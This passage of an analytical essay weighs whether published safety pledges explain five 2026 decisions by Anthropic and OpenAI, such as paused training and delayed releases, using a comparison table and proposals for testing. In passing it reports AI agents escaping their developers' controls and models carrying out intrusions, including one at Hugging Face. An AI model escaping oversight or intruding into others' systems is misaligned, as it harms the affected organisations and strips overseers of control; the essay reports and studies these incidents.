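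Anthropic probably gave up more earlier in the year. In a post defending the company's record, Amodei said it had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only selected partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his own estimate, given while answering a critic, that Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

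### What the five decisions have in common

| Decision | Was there a relevant pledge? | Did the company cite it? | Cost | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February | Yes, published limits on use | Partly; it also argued from reliability and democratic values | A contract worth up to $200 million, federal business and possibly billions in revenue | Leaders' convictions, staff and customers |
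| OpenAI halts some Astra work and restricts its release, August and September | Yes, the Preparedness Framework | Yes, it used the framework's levels | Some delay and restricted features | The Hugging Face intrusion, legal risk |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | None that clearly applied | No clear pledge to cite | Weeks of lost training | Agents escaping its controls |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None that clearly required it | No, Altman called it normal | A planned launch while a rival led | A poor product |
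| Anthropic delays training, November | The pause promise was gone | No, it called the measures experiments | At least six weeks and the work of more than 100 staff | Protection against theft, a commercial lead, lobbying |

Pledges seem to have mattered most in the first two decisions, where a published rule specified what the company should refuse or restrict. The other three decisions followed incidents, test results or changes in what leaders wanted. Outsiders will therefore overestimate the effect of pledges if they count every pause as a kept pledge.

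### How the two schools would read 2026

Aspirational theorists could argue that years of public warnings prepared the companies to act. By the time an agent escaped, OpenAI and Anthropic had hired people to look for such dangers and told the public the dangers were serious. Ignoring the escape would have been harder for them than for a company that had always called its product harmless. This explanation also accounts for the decisions that no specific pledge required.

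Promises can also spread between companies. Amodei says he asks new recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that the companies then usually take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic. Altman's promise of outside evaluators is a public example of this spread, although what OpenAI delivered was weaker than what he promised.

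Sceptics can explain most of these events without assuming that the companies' public statements influenced their conduct. OpenAI paused after its agents embarrassed it and exposed it to lawsuits. Anthropic could delay because it was ahead and had just raised $81 billion from its share sale. It kept selling its products throughout, and released new versions of its most capable models on 9 November. Tech Trenches notes that many of Anthropic's warnings came close to a product launch or a financing event, but acknowledges that this does not prove anyone planned the timing.

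Restraint can also support a campaign for rules that bind competitors. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using much more capable models to build their successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying voluntarily. Such a rule would benefit Anthropic commercially, since it would lose less ground to rivals by being careful, but a sincere company would also want the rule if it thought acting alone was ineffective.

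Anthropic's private lobbying makes its intentions harder to judge. Under the draft bill that leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In November Amodei called for regulators who could block training or release if they found the risk unacceptable, and for states to be free to set stricter rules. Anthropic may have changed its position because critics exposed the draft, as the theory of entrapment would predict, or it may have asked for more in public than it expected to get.

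### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Internal records from the time of each decision would best show whether a pledge influenced it. OpenAI's pledge contributed to the restrictions on Astra if staff used the Preparedness Framework to overcome managers' objections, but not if lawyers recommended the restrictions and someone added the references to the framework later. California's lawsuit could make some of these records public, and evaluators inside the companies could ask the people involved.

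Anthropic's decision in January will be another test, since it has promised to extend the delay if its safety work is unfinished. Extending the delay would be most informative if a rival had overtaken Anthropic by then, because a commercial lead could no longer explain the wait. Starting on time would be less informative, because the work might be complete. Outsiders would need METR's assessment, or something similar, to know whether it was.

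Researchers could also compare developers that faced similar problems but had made different promises. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists intrusions by Google's and Meta's models alongside those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If companies with stronger pledges consistently held back for longer after comparable incidents, that would be some evidence that the pledges mattered, but it would be weak because there are only four companies and the incidents differed in severity. Researchers would also need to find incidents that companies had not reported, since Google disclosed its intrusions only after a newspaper asked about them.
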